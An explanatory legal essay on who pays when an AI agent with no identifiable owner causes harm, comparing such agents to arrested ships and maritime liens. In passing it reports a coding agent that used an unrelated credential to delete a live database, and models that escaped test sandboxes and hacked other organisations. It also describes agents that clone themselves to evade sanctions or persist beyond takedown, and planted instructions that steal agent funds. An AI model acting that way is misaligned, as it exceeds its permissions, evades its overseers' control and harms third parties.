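# Liability for AI agents that no one controls: ship arrest, forfeiture and other claims against things

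## Suing a person and suing a thing

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, accounts or payments. When an agent causes a loss, the victim ordinarily sues the person who built it, set it running or had it working on their behalf. A few older legal mechanisms allow a claim against a thing instead. A court can detain a ship and sell it to pay the people it has injured, and in old English law the Crown could take an object that had caused a death. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, Google DeepMind, October 2025) proposed treating AI agents with no identifiable owner the same way as ships.

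The main example is an AI system that earns enough money to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) describes a newsletter business that could work this way. Software compiles the newsletter by scraping the web, emails it to subscribers and charges them automatically. If the record of its ownership disappeared, the newsletter would still go out. Suppose that its scraper overloads a small firm's website and corrupts the order records, costing the firm $40,000. The agent's deployer (the person or organisation that set it running) died six years earlier, and the heirs divided the estate without knowing that the agent existed. The code is free software with dozens of contributors. The agent's wallet, an account for digital assets that anyone with its secret key can open, contains $3,000.

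### Why ordinary liability needs a person

Negligence is the general claim for careless harm. The firm would have to show that a defendant owed it reasonable care, failed to take that care and so caused the loss. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) points out that the American Law Institute's *Restatement*, an influential summary of US case law, places this duty on an "actor" whose conduct creates the risk. The deployer was such an actor and may well have been careless, for instance by setting no limit on how fast the scraper could send requests. But the deployer is dead and the estate is gone. The agent cannot take the deployer's place, because in current law an AI system is property and owes no duties. Courts treat animals the same way, so the victim of a dog bite sues the owner or keeper rather than the dog.

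Product liability can relieve the victim of proving carelessness, but the victim still needs a seller to sue, usually a business that sold a defective product. The *Restatement*'s wording focuses on tangible goods distributed commercially. Volunteers who gave away pieces of code do not fit that description well, and perhaps none of them knew what the finished agent would do.

Employers and principals can owe damages for wrongs that others commit on their behalf. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) quotes the standard American definition of agency, which arises when one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. An AI agent is not a person, so it is not an agent in this legal sense. Kolt uses agency law as a model for new rules without claiming that it already applies. Under that model,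 a principal would owe damages for harm that the agent did within its authority, harm that the principal later ratified, and harm that resulted from carelessness in selecting, training or supervising the agent. All of these rules require a principal. Even where there is one, they fit awkwardly because liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal exercised. An operator could therefore reduce its liability by controlling its AI less, a perverse incentive that Kolt discusses.

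The newsletter has no controlling principal, meaning an identifiable person who can direct or stop the agent and on whose behalf it acts. An agent that keeps running without one is an ownerless agent, whether the principal died, was dissolved, lost the keys or is hidden, or the agent was designed to have none.

Many victims of AI agents will have somebody to sue, and the law is moving towards making that person answer for the harm. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, a 2025 California statute bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues more broadly that tort law needs only targeted refinements, since courts already handle comparable puzzles about causation in medical malpractice. That is a good reply to the claim that AI is too unpredictable for ordinary liability.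 But neither the statute nor Herbosch's argument helps the firm in the newsletter case, because it has no developer or deployer within reach to sue.

In a paper whose abstract appears in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan separates deployments where one firm builds and runs the agent, those where the developer and deployer are different but known, and those where neither can be identified. Rajagopalan then tests each against agency law, product liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability. All five fail in the third case, at different points but always because the person who should bear responsibility is missing.

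Neither of two recent frameworks for governing agents provides a way to pay the firm its $40,000. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) leaves the legal status of agents that outlive their principals to scholars and lawmakers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sets out a system of registration and expiring credentials that would shut a detached agent out of every service the system covers, which might limit later harm.

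### What each kind of claim can reach

Lawyers call a claim against a person in personam and a claim against a thing in rem. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Shaffer v. Heitner* (1977), Justice Marshall distinguished the two by the judgment's effect. An in personam judgment imposes a personal debt on the defendant, payable from whatever the defendant owns. An in rem judgment disposes of the property before the court and puts no personal debt on its owner. The firm could enforce a $40,000 in personam judgment against a living deployer's savings, salary or house. It would collect at most $3,000 from an in rem judgment against the agent's wallet, and nobody would owe the other $37,000.

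Under the rules of the 1870s, a claimant who could not find the defendant had to seize the defendant's property before judgment, as Marshall's account of *Pennoyer v. Neff* illustrates. A man named Mitchell sued Neff in Oregon over attorney's fees. Neff lived elsewhere and Mitchell said he could not find his address, so Mitchell gave notice by publication, won, and had the sheriff sell Neff's land. The Supreme Court later treated the judgment as void because nobody had served Neff with papers inside Oregon or seized the land before the judgment, and Neff got the land back. If Mitchell had attached the land at the outset, Neff's absence would not have defeated him, because a court's power over property in its territory was then enough.

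The thing seized can be intangible. In 1905 the Supreme Court let a Maryland creditor of a man named Balk collect from Harris, who owed Balk money and was visiting Maryland, because the debt counted as Balk's property. In *Shaffer* a court officer seized about 82,000 shares in the Greyhound Corporation, worth some $1.2 million, through "stop transfer" orders on the company's books. As far as the record showed, none of the share certificates was in Delaware, where the suit took place. Both seizures worked because whoever owed the debt or kept the share register complied, but with a wallet there may be no such person.

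The Court nevertheless ruled against the seizure in *Shaffer*. The shares were unrelated to the dispute, which concerned the conduct of the company's officers and directors, and the shares' legal presence in Delaware did not by itself entitle Delaware's courts to hear the case. Marshall's reasoning applies to much more than company shares. A court that asserts power over a thing is in substance asserting power over people's interests in it, so the court needs a fair basis for doing so, and someone must make reasonable efforts to notify the owners.

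An in rem judgment in the strict sense settles the interests of everyone in the property, so if the agent has no known owner, the firm would not have to work out which heir, if any, now owns the wallet. A narrower form, quasi in rem, settles only the interests of particular people, though the Court generally uses "in rem" for both. But seizure often works by bringing an owner to court. Delaware's courts routinely released seized property once the defendant appeared, because the purpose was to force an appearance. If nobody is left to appear, the claimant has only the seized property and whatever it sells for.

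### The argument from ships

None of these seizures required the thing to be a legal person. Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties, own property and be sued in one's own name. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) explains that most legal systems recognise natural persons, who are human beings, and juridical persons, such as companies. A state could extend this status to AI systems, though Mukherjee and Chang note that Idaho and Utah have legislated against doing so. But Neff's land had no legal personality either, and a sheriff could have seized it. Treating an agent like a ship might therefore mean making it property that a court can take, or making it a defendant in its own right. Leibo and colleagues favour making it a defendant, for reasons that come from their wider theory of personhood. The comparison with ships lends some support to both approaches.

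Leibo and colleagues draw on maritime law. A ship moves about and can do immense damage, while its owner may live abroad or hide behind a chain of shell companies in a jurisdiction that will not cooperate. By their account, maritime law personified the vessel so that claimants always had a defendant. If the owners do not come forward and satisfy the claim, the court can sell the vessel or its cargo. Leibo and colleagues see the same problem in an AI agent whose owner has died or whose code comes from a worldwide network of contributors. They suggest that a judgment against the agent could likewise let a court seize its operating capital or "arrest" its core software.

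They do not set this out as a numbered argument. Reconstructed, it has five premises:

1. Some harms will come from AI agents for which courts can hold no person to account.
2. The law can hold a thing liable even when no person is liable.
3. An AI agent offers a definite thing to hold.
4. A court can take hold of that thing.
5. The thing is worth enough to compensate victims or to induce care.

The conclusion is that the law should treat such agents as it treats ships.

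Leibo and colleagues start from a forecast that ownerless agents will be common. They reject the obvious remedy of requiring every agent to have a human or corporate sponsor, since a sponsor can die or disappear as easily as an owner. Fagan is less concerned, arguing that property law can supply a new owner, for example by giving an abandoned agent in the cloud to the first party who gains access and takes custody of it. This would reduce the number of ownerless agents over time, but it would do less for the newsletter's victim, since someone who takes over the agent after the loss did not cause it.

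There is disagreement about what it means for a thing to be liable. The U.S. Supreme Court observed in 1977 that most commentators considered a proceeding against property to be a proceeding against its owners. If they are right, arresting a ship is a way of reaching an absent shipowner, and it is a weaker precedent for an agent that has no owner. A defender of the analogy can reply that the sale of the ship pays the creditor either way. That is true of compensation, but seizure also puts pressure on an owner who wants the ship back.

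A court may be unable to reach a thing even when the claimant can identify it. A claimant might know exactly which wallet received the newsletter's income but be unable to open it. Or a hosting company might switch off one copy of the agent on a court's order while another copy kept running elsewhere. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that an agent under sanction could clone itself and acquire new credentials. They propose mandatory registration for agents that take part in the economy, so that a court can seize an agent's registered title, which is its permission to operate.

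The premise about worth has two halves because liability has two aims. Kolt gives these as compensating the injured and making developers and operators more careful. A $3,000 wallet would cover little of a firm's $40,000 loss. It might still encourage care if a deployer, while alive, minded losing it, or if the agent changed its behaviour to protect its funds. In an abstract on Marginal Revolution, Rajagopalan is sceptical of any scheme that only grants agents legal status, because bare personhood would give the claimant a defendant to name but no representative, no assets and no way to make the agent stop.

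The five premises also have to be true of the same agents, and this may be the hardest condition to meet. An agent with a registered title, an account at a regulated bank and a contract with one hosting company is easy to identify and seize, but its paperwork probably leads to a person. The firm can then sue that person and does not need a claim against a thing. Agents that leave no person to sue, particularly those whose deployers meant to hide, are likely to lack the records and intermediaries through which a court could act.

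## What it means for an agent to have no controlling principal

The argument from ships assumes that AI agents will cause some harms for which courts can hold no person accountable. The best-known reports of "rogue" agents in 2026 support this premise less than they seem to, because those agents belonged to identifiable companies. An agent may run unsupervised, disobey its instructions, have a hidden owner, or have no owner. A victim lacks someone to sue only in the last two cases, and a hidden owner may still be found.

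### Four conditions that are easy to confuse

An unsupervised agent acts without anyone checking each step. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In late April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credentials problem while working in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers try out changes. In a file that had nothing to do with its task, the agent came across a token for PocketOS's cloud hosting account, and it used this token to wipe the volume where the live database was stored. Apparently nobody approved the deletion. A rental business that lost bookings as a result could still bring a claim against PocketOS, which had put the agent to work, and perhaps against the suppliers of the tool and the model. The lack of supervision would help its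 claim, because it is evidence of carelessness.

A disobedient agent acts against its instructions or beyond the limits its operator set. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments, reached the open internet and broke into other organisations' systems. The organisations that OpenAI's agents hacked included Hugging Face, a hub for open-source AI. *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* (Zweifel-Keegan) attributes that breach to OpenAI's failure to seal off the test environment properly (improper sandboxing). Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but Hugging Face knows which company ran the test and can sue it.

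Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, has taken the same view of who should be held responsible. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he refused to treat agents as independent actors. He said that if someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, people do not respond with "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" He also criticised companies for describing agents in human terms, which he saw as an attempt to avoid liability for outcomes the companies had caused. Within days, news reports confirmed that the FTC had opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for safety.

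Ferguson's comparison fits a tool that follows instructions better than it fits the break-ins, which nobody had asked for. The companies' responsibility has to rest on something else, such as the access they gave the models or the weakness of the barriers around them. Ferguson hints at this in remarking that "audit trails tell the real story", which Zweifel-Keegan takes to mean that companies will need logs showing who authorised a task, what permissions they granted and what limits they enforced.

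Even when the company behind an agent is known, a particular law may not cover it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that hacking statutes fit agents poorly. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, requires a person to access a computer intentionally, and a company whose agent broke in unprompted may have had no such intention. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports similar doubts among experts about whether US law covers rogue agents, at a time when the White House preferred lawsuits to new rules. Congress could close this gap by rewriting the statute, and the company would still exist to answer for what its agent did. A claim against the agent would add little, because the company has far more to pay with.

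Suppose the newsletter business has a hidden owner, a living deployer who adjusts the scraper every week and collects the profits under a false name. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) lists anonymity as one of three new sources of harm that arise when agents can use cryptocurrency, alongside autonomy and automaticity. It traces all three to features of blockchains, the shared ledgers that record such payments, including the use of pseudonyms. The firm whose order records the scraper corrupted cannot identify the deployer, so for now it has nobody to sue. If an investigator later connected the profits to a bank account, the firm might then have an ordinary negligence claim for its $40,000. Seizing the wallet in the meantime would take money from a living person, who might come to court to get it back, as the owners of seized property did in Delaware.

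If the deployer is dead, no investigation can find anyone who controls the newsletter. The firm can take what is in the wallet, but nobody will appear to defend it, and the loss won't make anyone run their other agents more carefully. An agent with a hidden owner and an agent with none both count as ownerless, but only a hidden owner can be found or deterred. People may also wrongly assume that an agent has no controller because no one governs the environment it operates in. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes open environments in which agents meet over public infrastructure with no central authority, but every agent there may still have an owner.

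### How an agent loses its principal

In *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), Hu and Fangting discuss agents whose owners die, lose their keys or belong to a collective that falls apart. They call such agents feral, by analogy with domesticated animals that have gone wild. The paper is a work of speculative design that imagines a technical standard from 2035 requiring every agent to have a named heir. It is therefore better evidence of how agents could become ownerless than of how often they do.

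The simplest way for an agent to lose its controlling principal is for its deployer to die. A blockchain's rules don't distinguish a dead owner's wallet from a living owner's, and automatic card payments to a hosting company can also continue after the death, at least until the card expires. The deployer's control ends at once, but a victim may still be able to claim against the estate for a time. The newsletter's victim came too late to do so.

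A deployer who loses the keys to an agent may be unable to direct or stop it but is otherwise an ordinary defendant. A firm harmed by a scraper, for example, could argue that the deployer was careless to launch it with no speed limit, or to keep the only means of stopping it on one laptop, which was then lost. The agent would have no controlling principal, but a court could still hold the deployer liable, so this case does not meet the premise that no one can be held to account.

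The collectives Hu and Fangting have in mind are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members typically hold funds in common and vote on decisions through programs on a blockchain. A DAO can become inactive without formally closing. If members stop voting, nobody has the authority to change the agent's instructions, though many of the members may be alive and some may be traceable. Whether any of them owes the firm money would depend on how local law treats the DAO.

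A concealed principal still has full control of the agent, but the victim does not know who the principal is. The agent can later become truly ownerless without any outward sign. If a deployer who used a false name dies, the agent still sends its newsletter the next morning, and an observer who could not identify the deployer has no way of noticing the death.

Finally, a deployer can give up control on purpose. Hu and Fangting describe sealed areas of a processor that can generate and hold an agent's keys so that even the deployer cannot extract them. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) expect some people to release such agents as open-ended experiments, and compare them with the people who launched Bitcoin and the free-software project GNU. They expect other deployers to have malicious aims. But giving up control is still the deployer's decision, and it looks careless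 if the agent later does harm. Qu and colleagues would hold people liable if they materially enabled or benefited from such a deployment, especially if they left out required safeguards. The victim of a deliberately ownerless agent therefore lacks a defendant only if the deployer is also dead, hidden or otherwise out of reach.

An agent therefore has no controlling principal only if no identifiable person controls it now and no one remains who can be held responsible for launching it.

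### Agents that pay their own way

Most abandoned software stops when somebody's credit card expires. An agent that earns money can keep going, which is why Leibo and colleagues used one as their main example. Qu and colleagues offer the fullest account of what this would take. By their definition, a self-sovereign agent is a lasting AI system that obtains and spends whatever it needs to keep running, and that makes plans and carries them out online with no person continuously involved. They distinguish four levels:

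1. A tool-assisted agent can carry out long tasks, but a human sponsor supplies its accounts, computing and money. It stops when the sponsor shuts it down.
2. An economically self-sustained agent holds and spends its own funds and earns enough to cover its costs. It still depends on a particular host or account, so closing that account can disable it however much money it has.
3. A persistent agent no longer depends on any single running copy, because new copies appear faster than others can take them down.
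4. A fully self-sovereign agent can also revise its own strategies, tools and code as conditions change.

The newsletter is at level 2. It pays its bills out of subscriptions, but one hosting company could switch it off.

The threshold for level 2 is a break-even condition. Over some period, such as a month, expected revenue must be at least as large as operating cost:

E[R] ≥ C

Here E[R] is the revenue the agent can expect on average and C is the sum of five costs: running the AI model, external tools, cloud computing and storage, transaction fees, and work wasted on failures and retries. With invented but plausible figures, a month of the newsletter might look like this:

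| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue from 40 subscribers at $5 each | $200 |
| Running the model | $90 |
| Email service and other tools | $25 |
| Server and storage | $40 |
| Transaction fees | $10 |
| Failures and retries | $15 |
| Total cost | $180 |
| Surplus | $20 |

The newsletter passes with $20 a month to spare. In the six years after the deployer's death it would have saved $1,440, nearly half of the $3,000 in its wallet. If half the subscribers canceled and costs stayed at $180, the newsletter would fail the test and lose $80 a month, but the $3,000 would keep it going for another three years. An agent can therefore remain ownerless and active for a long time without breaking even if it has savings or its deployer paid some bills in advance.

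The newsletter looks self-sustaining only because the five costs leave out harm to other people. Its victim bears the $40,000 loss, which the newsletter would need about 167 years to earn at $20 a month.

It is unclear how close real agents come to breaking even. Qu and colleagues illustrate their idea with an agent that earns $5, for example by designing a poster, and spends $0.75 on running costs, but those numbers come from a diagram, not a measurement. They also cite a developer's report that an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They put the cost of running an agent on one recent model at roughly a dollar an hour. At that rate, an agent working around the clock would cost $168 a week, leaving about $32 of the $200 for all other expenses.

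Benchmarks offer somewhat better evidence. According to Qu and colleagues, studies of paid work have found that agents can earn more than they cost on a range of tasks. But most of these benchmarks give the agent one isolated task at a time, whereas an agent with no sponsor would have to find work, get paid and deal with several platforms for months. Platforms may demand identity checks or ban automated accounts. Attackers can trick the agent into sending them its money by planting instructions in material it reads. Profitable kinds of work can disappear. Qu and colleagues acknowledge all of this but still regard self-sovereign agents as a near-term possibility.

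An agent that reached level 4 could still have an owner or work for someone, because the definition concerns only whether the agent needs people to keep running. Qu and colleagues describe arrangements in which each copy of the agent keeps its own earnings, all copies share a wallet with the developer, or each copy passes part of its surplus to the developer as a kind of tax. They expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, since developers have an obvious reason to prefer them. A claimant could try to trace those payments to the person receiving them, who may have directed the agent or at least profited from it.

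### Do ownerless agents exist yet?

Spore.fun is one of the real projects closest to the agents that Qu and colleagues describe. It began in 2024, and according to Hu and Fangting, its agents run on language models, hold their own wallets and social media accounts, issue digital tokens to raise money and produce successor agents. A study they cite followed these agents as some survived in the market and others died out, and found that descendants came to behave differently from one another. This is good evidence that software can handle its own funds and copy itself within a system that people built for the purpose, but weaker evidence of economic independence. Qu and colleagues count Spore.fun as only a partial case, along with Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. They observe that most projects of this type depend on a single source of income,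 usually the launch of a "meme coin", a token that people buy mainly because it is attracting attention. According to both papers, agents that outlive their owners are mostly still in the future.

Giving an agent a wallet does not free it from human control. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a research group that spans several universities. They distinguish intelligence autonomy, the ability to act on one's own perception and learning without following fixed rules, from execution autonomy, which an agent has if others cannot easily tamper with it or shut it down. Current agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy, but an administrator can usually switch off the servers they run on. A wallet adds neither kind. It automates payments, so the agent doesn't need approval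 for each one, and conventional financial systems can do the same. *VET Your Agent* (2025) goes further, arguing that whoever hosts a seemingly autonomous agent controls it completely.

These findings suggest that present-day agents are still within someone's reach, but they do not show that every agent has a principal. The company hosting the newsletter can turn off its server, but the newsletter does not act on the company's behalf, and the company may not know what the server is doing. Allen and colleagues themselves list unstoppable autonomous agents among the dangers that could come from combining AI with decentralised systems.

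*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026), a second study with an IC3 connection, examined what such agents do in practice. Yu, Zhao and Sui, whose affiliations also include Stanford and the investment firm Pantera Capital, began with about 1,900 cryptocurrency projects that carried an AI label. They kept the 1,035 that used blockchain-based financial services, existed mainly for investment and presented themselves as using AI. After excluding trading bots that people run for themselves, they chose ten projects for closer study, favouring the largest of each type. Three actively traded with pooled money, two followed passive strategies such as earning interest on deposits, and five gave advice or simulated trades.

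They also interviewed core contributors to two popular systems for building agents, ElizaOS and Virtuals Protocol. Users had launched more than 17,000 agents on Virtuals by September 2025, but its team described few as capable of advanced execution. Most were basic connections between existing services. The ElizaOS team thought language models could not trade well without human insight. That judgement may already be out of date, because the study covers October 2024 to November 2025 and models have improved quickly since.

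In a separate part of the study, Yu and colleagues found that by the end of February 2026, the treasuries of 11 agent projects had gained a total of $34.3 million on paper, while the 925,323 holders of the projects' tokens had together lost $191.7 million. The treasuries' gains came from changes in the value of the tokens they held. The researchers did not compare these gains with the cost of running the agents, so their figures cannot show whether any of the projects met the break-even condition.

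The study's most useful finding on ownership is that identifiable teams or DAOs operated all ten agents in the sample. None was truly ownerless, and by this account none had a wholly hidden operator, although a DAO can have a public name and members whom nobody can identify. But the selection method made an ownerless agent unlikely to appear. An agent that has lost its owner probably has no marketing, no funding round and few users, so it would rarely be among the largest of its type. Even if the ten had been a random sample, finding no ownerless agents among them would be compatible with a true share of about a quarter.

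This evidence contains no confirmed case of a truly ownerless agent. The summer break-ins and the PocketOS deletion lead to named companies, and the accounts of Spore.fun do not establish that any of its agents has lost everyone who could answer for it. The number of agents with hidden owners is unknown. Yu and colleagues mention pseudonymous operators as a feature of the market but do not count them. The first premise is therefore still a forecast. Its modest version, that some ownerless agents will exist and that one will eventually hurt somebody, is easy to believe, since the newsletter case requires little more than subscription software and a deployer who dies. Leibo and colleagues expect ownerless agents to be common, but the evidence does not yet support that.

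An ownerless agent may also be hard to recognise. Four of the ten projects had public wallet addresses, but Yu and colleagues could not tell from the ledger whether software had made the transactions or a person had signed them by hand. A claimant looking at the newsletter's wallet would have the same difficulty telling whether the deployer had died or was hiding.

If the victim of an ownerless agent can recover only what the agent holds, a living deployer facing a $40,000 claim has good reason to disappear and leave behind an agent holding $3,000. A court that allowed claims against agents would therefore have to decide how hard a claimant must first search for a responsible person. *Pennoyer v. Neff* shows the risk of too short a search, since the missing owner later turned up.

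## Maritime liens and the arrest of ships

Much of the modern law on claims against ships goes back to a collision in the Humber estuary in northern England. A Scottish coaster, the *Bold Buccleugh*, ran into and sank the *William*, which was lying at anchor. As Tettenborn recounts in *The Maritime Lien*, Bell, an owner of the *William*, sued the coaster's owners in Edinburgh and arrested their ship at Leith, having a court detain it as security for his claim. The owners put up bail, got the ship back, and sold it a few weeks later to a man named Harmer. Bell then started a second case in London and arrested the ship again when it docked at Hull.

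In *Harmer v Errington Bell and Others* (1851), now better known as *The Bold Buccleugh*, the Privy Council allowed Bell to enforce a collision claim against a ship that had since been sold. The buyer, Harmer, had not known about the collision. He argued that he owed Bell nothing, and that Bell could not sue in London while a case about the same collision was under way in Edinburgh. Sir John Jervis rejected both arguments. He held that the collision itself had given Bell a property right in the ship, so the sellers could only pass on a ship already subject to Bell's claim. The London case was brought to enforce that right, while the Edinburgh case was against the former owners personally, so the Edinburgh case did not block the London one.

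Bell's right was a maritime lien, a claim that attaches to a ship when certain events occur and remains when the ship changes owners. Harmer had not caused the collision, but he still took the ship subject to Bell's claim. A similar right over AI agents would fill a gap in Fagan's proposal to give abandoned agents new owners. The firm could claim against the newsletter and its wallet even after somebody else had taken them over. But people might be less willing to adopt an abandoned agent if they could not find out what harm it had already done.

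### From the collision to the sale

English law recognises four main kinds of maritime lien. They secure claims for collision damage, salvage (rescuing a ship in danger), the crew's wages and bottomry, an obsolete type of loan that the shipowner had to repay only if the ship returned safely. American law recognises more, including liens for some suppliers of fuel and other necessaries. A lien arises when the event behind the claim happens. The claimant does not need a contract, possession of the ship or an entry in a register.

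At this stage the lien is incomplete, and the claimant must go to court to enforce it. The court then treats the lien as dating from the original event, so Bell's claim came before Harmer's purchase even though the second arrest followed the purchase. A claimant who waits too long can lose the lien, especially if others have acquired interests in the ship in the meantime.

To enforce the lien, the claimant asks a court to arrest the ship, usually while it is in port. A detained ship earns nothing, so an owner who can afford it will normally offer bail or a bank guarantee to have it released. The claim then continues against that security. The owners of the *Bold Buccleugh* gave bail at Leith, and the ship returned to service while the case continued in Edinburgh.

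If nobody offers security and the claim succeeds, the court can sell the ship. The buyer takes it free of earlier liens, and the claimants share the proceeds instead. A private sale does not remove the liens, as Harmer discovered. According to *The Sea Corporation* (Anderson, 2023), only an in rem proceeding in a federal admiralty court can extinguish a maritime lien in the United States. Clean title also helps the claimants, since few bidders would pay full price for a ship that might be subject to millions of dollars in hidden claims.

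The costs of the arrest and sale come out of the proceeds first. The wage, salvage and collision liens generally come next, and then the mortgage. English judges have some discretion over how they rank the liens, and they often put a later lien ahead of an earlier one, whereas most other forms of security rank the earlier one first. Anderson describes a similar last-in-time rule in American law, along with a tradition of paying the crew's wages before other claims.

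Suppose a court sells a ship for $5 million, and the sale costs $0.2 million. The crew is owed $0.3 million in wages, the owners of another vessel have a $4 million collision claim, and a bank has a $3 million mortgage. If the court pays the sale costs first, then the wages, the collision claim and the mortgage in that order, $4.5 million is left after wages. The other vessel's owners receive their full $4 million, and the bank gets the remaining $0.5 million. If the collision claim were $8 million, the owners would take all $4.5 million and the bank would get nothing.

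| Claim, in order of payment | Paid, with a $4m collision claim | Unpaid | Paid, with an $8m collision claim | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale costs ($0.2m) | $0.2m | $0 | $0.2m | $0 |
| Wages ($0.3m) | $0.3m | $0 | $0.3m | $0 |
| Collision claim | $4.0m | $0 | $4.5m | $3.5m |
| Mortgage ($3m) | $0.5m | $2.5m | $0 | $3.0m |
| Total | $5.0m | $2.5m | $5.0m | $6.5m |

A solvent owner might have to pay some of the shortfall, although shipowners can often limit their total liability. If there is no owner to sue, the collision victims in the second case lose $3.5 million and the bank loses $3 million. The lien helps the victims a great deal by putting them ahead of the bank, but they cannot recover more from the ship than its $5 million value.

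The newsletter's wallet contains only $3,000 and has no mortgage on it, so a lien would help the firm recover more only if somebody else also had a claim to the money. For example, if the dead deployer had left a large unpaid credit card bill, a lien would let the firm take the $3,000 ahead of the card company.

The claim must also relate to the particular ship under arrest. *The limits of the English Admiralty Court's in rem jurisdiction* (2025), an article by the law firm Hill Dickinson, describes a dispute over 14 yachts that had berthed at a marina after a round-the-world race. The marina claimed £25,830 in fees from the race's founder and arrested one yacht, the *Explorer*, for the whole amount. The court limited the claim against the yacht to its own berthing fees of £2,171.36. The marina could pursue the rest only in personam, against the founder himself. The victim of an ownerless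 agent would have no such person to sue, and if the agent had divided its money among 14 wallets, a similar rule might prevent the victim from recovering most of it.

### A weaker right that needs a person

The marina was relying on the statutory right of arrest, which exists in English law alongside the maritime lien. Parliament began to develop this right in 1840, and it now covers almost every type of maritime claim, but it is much less powerful than a lien. In *The Henrich Björn* (1886), Northcote had supplied necessaries to a ship, and its owners sold it before he arrested it. The House of Lords ruled that he had no maritime lien, so the sale defeated his claim against the ship.

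The courts in that case treated statutory arrest as a way to reach the assets of whoever would be liable in personam, so the claimant could not use it once that person no longer owned the ship. With a few exceptions, a statutory claim also ranks behind a mortgage, and it gives the claimant no priority if the owner was already insolvent when proceedings began. A maritime lien has none of these problems.

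This difference matters because Leibo and colleagues refer simply to "arrest". A power of arrest modelled on the English statute would not help the newsletter's victim, since the statute assumes that somebody is liable in personam and links the ship to that person. Only the maritime lien could support the premise that the law can hold a thing liable even when no person is liable.

### Ships that were liable when their owners were not

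The best support for that premise is *The China*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in its December 1868 term. In July 1863 the British steamship *China* left New York for Liverpool and sank the brig *Kentucky* near Sandy Hook. New York law required the masters of foreign ships to take a licensed pilot, and a master who refused still had to pay the fee to the first pilot who offered. The crew of the *China* obeyed the pilot's orders, and the pilot's gross mismanagement alone caused the collision. The shipowners argued that they should not have to pay for the mistakes of a pilot the state had forced on them.

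The court agreed that the law had compelled the ship to take the pilot, but it held the ship liable anyway. Justice Swayne based this partly on medieval maritime law, under which claims were mainly against the vessel and the owner could escape liability by abandoning it to the creditors. He also reasoned that a pilot would often be too poor to pay for a serious collision, so the people with the largest losses would be the least likely to recover them. A similar concern led Leibo and colleagues to compare AI agents with ships.

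The same court decided a second pilot case, *Homer Ramsdell Transportation Company v. La Compagnie Générale Transatlantique*, in 1901. The French steamship *La Bretagne* had struck a pier in New York harbour in December 1892 and done more than $13,000 of damage. Again the law had required the ship to take a pilot, and the pilot alone was at fault. The pier's owner sued the shipping company rather than the ship, because admiralty courts did not then hear claims for damage done on land. The court ruled that the company owed nothing. A shipowner is liable for its employees because it chooses them and gives them orders, and the company had not chosen this pilot.

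The two pilots had made the same kind of mistake, and neither shipowner was to blame. The *Kentucky*'s owners could recover from the ship, while the pier's owner had only a claim against the pilot. A claim against a thing can therefore succeed where a claim against its owner would fail.

The decision in The *China* does not show that a ship can be liable when no person is. The pilot was personally at fault, though he probably couldn't pay. The ship also had owners, who fought the case up to the Supreme Court. Swayne thought the loss should fall on them rather than on the owners of the innocent vessel, because the pilot worked for their benefit, they paid for the service and they had chosen to send their ship to New York. His decision is good authority for making owners bear, through their ship, a loss that was not their fault, but none of his reasons applies to an agent that has no owner.

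### The British cases

An English court would probably have released the *China*. By the 1860s English judges had settled that a ship was not liable for a collision caused solely by a compulsory pilot, because they treated the ship's liability and the owner's as the same thing. Some of them disliked the result. The admiralty judge Sir Robert Phillimore complained in 1868 that the exemption was "fruitful of injustice".

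The House of Lords stated the link between ship and owner in broader terms in December 1892. In *The Castlegate*, a ship's master claimed a lien for money he had spent on the ship's account. He lost because he had no authority to borrow on the shipowner's credit. Lord Watson also declared that no maritime lien could attach to a ship for a sum its owner did not personally owe. About six months later, in *The Utopia* (1893), the Privy Council called this link a well-recognised principle of maritime law but qualified it. If a ship's owners or their employees carelessly caused a collision, the lien would survive the ship's sale to someone who was not liable. Without such carelessness at the time of the collision, no lien would arise.

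Cremean (2024) criticises the principle in *Liability In Rem without Liability In Personam*. He argues that Lord Watson turned a narrow point about a master's authority into a rule for every kind of lien, which was not necessary to decide the case. That criticism is fair. Cremean also suspects that Watson, a Scottish lawyer with no admiralty background, did not fully understand the subject, and thinks the exception for ships that have changed hands further undermines the rule. But the exception is compatible with the rule if the rule requires only that somebody be liable when the lien arises, not that they still own the ship when the claimant enforces it.

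Later English judges relaxed the rule but did not abandon it. In *The Ripon City* (1897), Gorell Barnes J concluded that a lien could sometimes bind the property of an owner who was not personally liable. An example is a ship in the hands of a charterer, who hires it and may run it as if they owned it. In *The Tervaete* (1922), Scrutton LJ agreed, but said that whoever possessed the ship with the owner's permission must be liable. Otherwise, as Cremean acknowledges, a thief could burden a stolen ship with liens.

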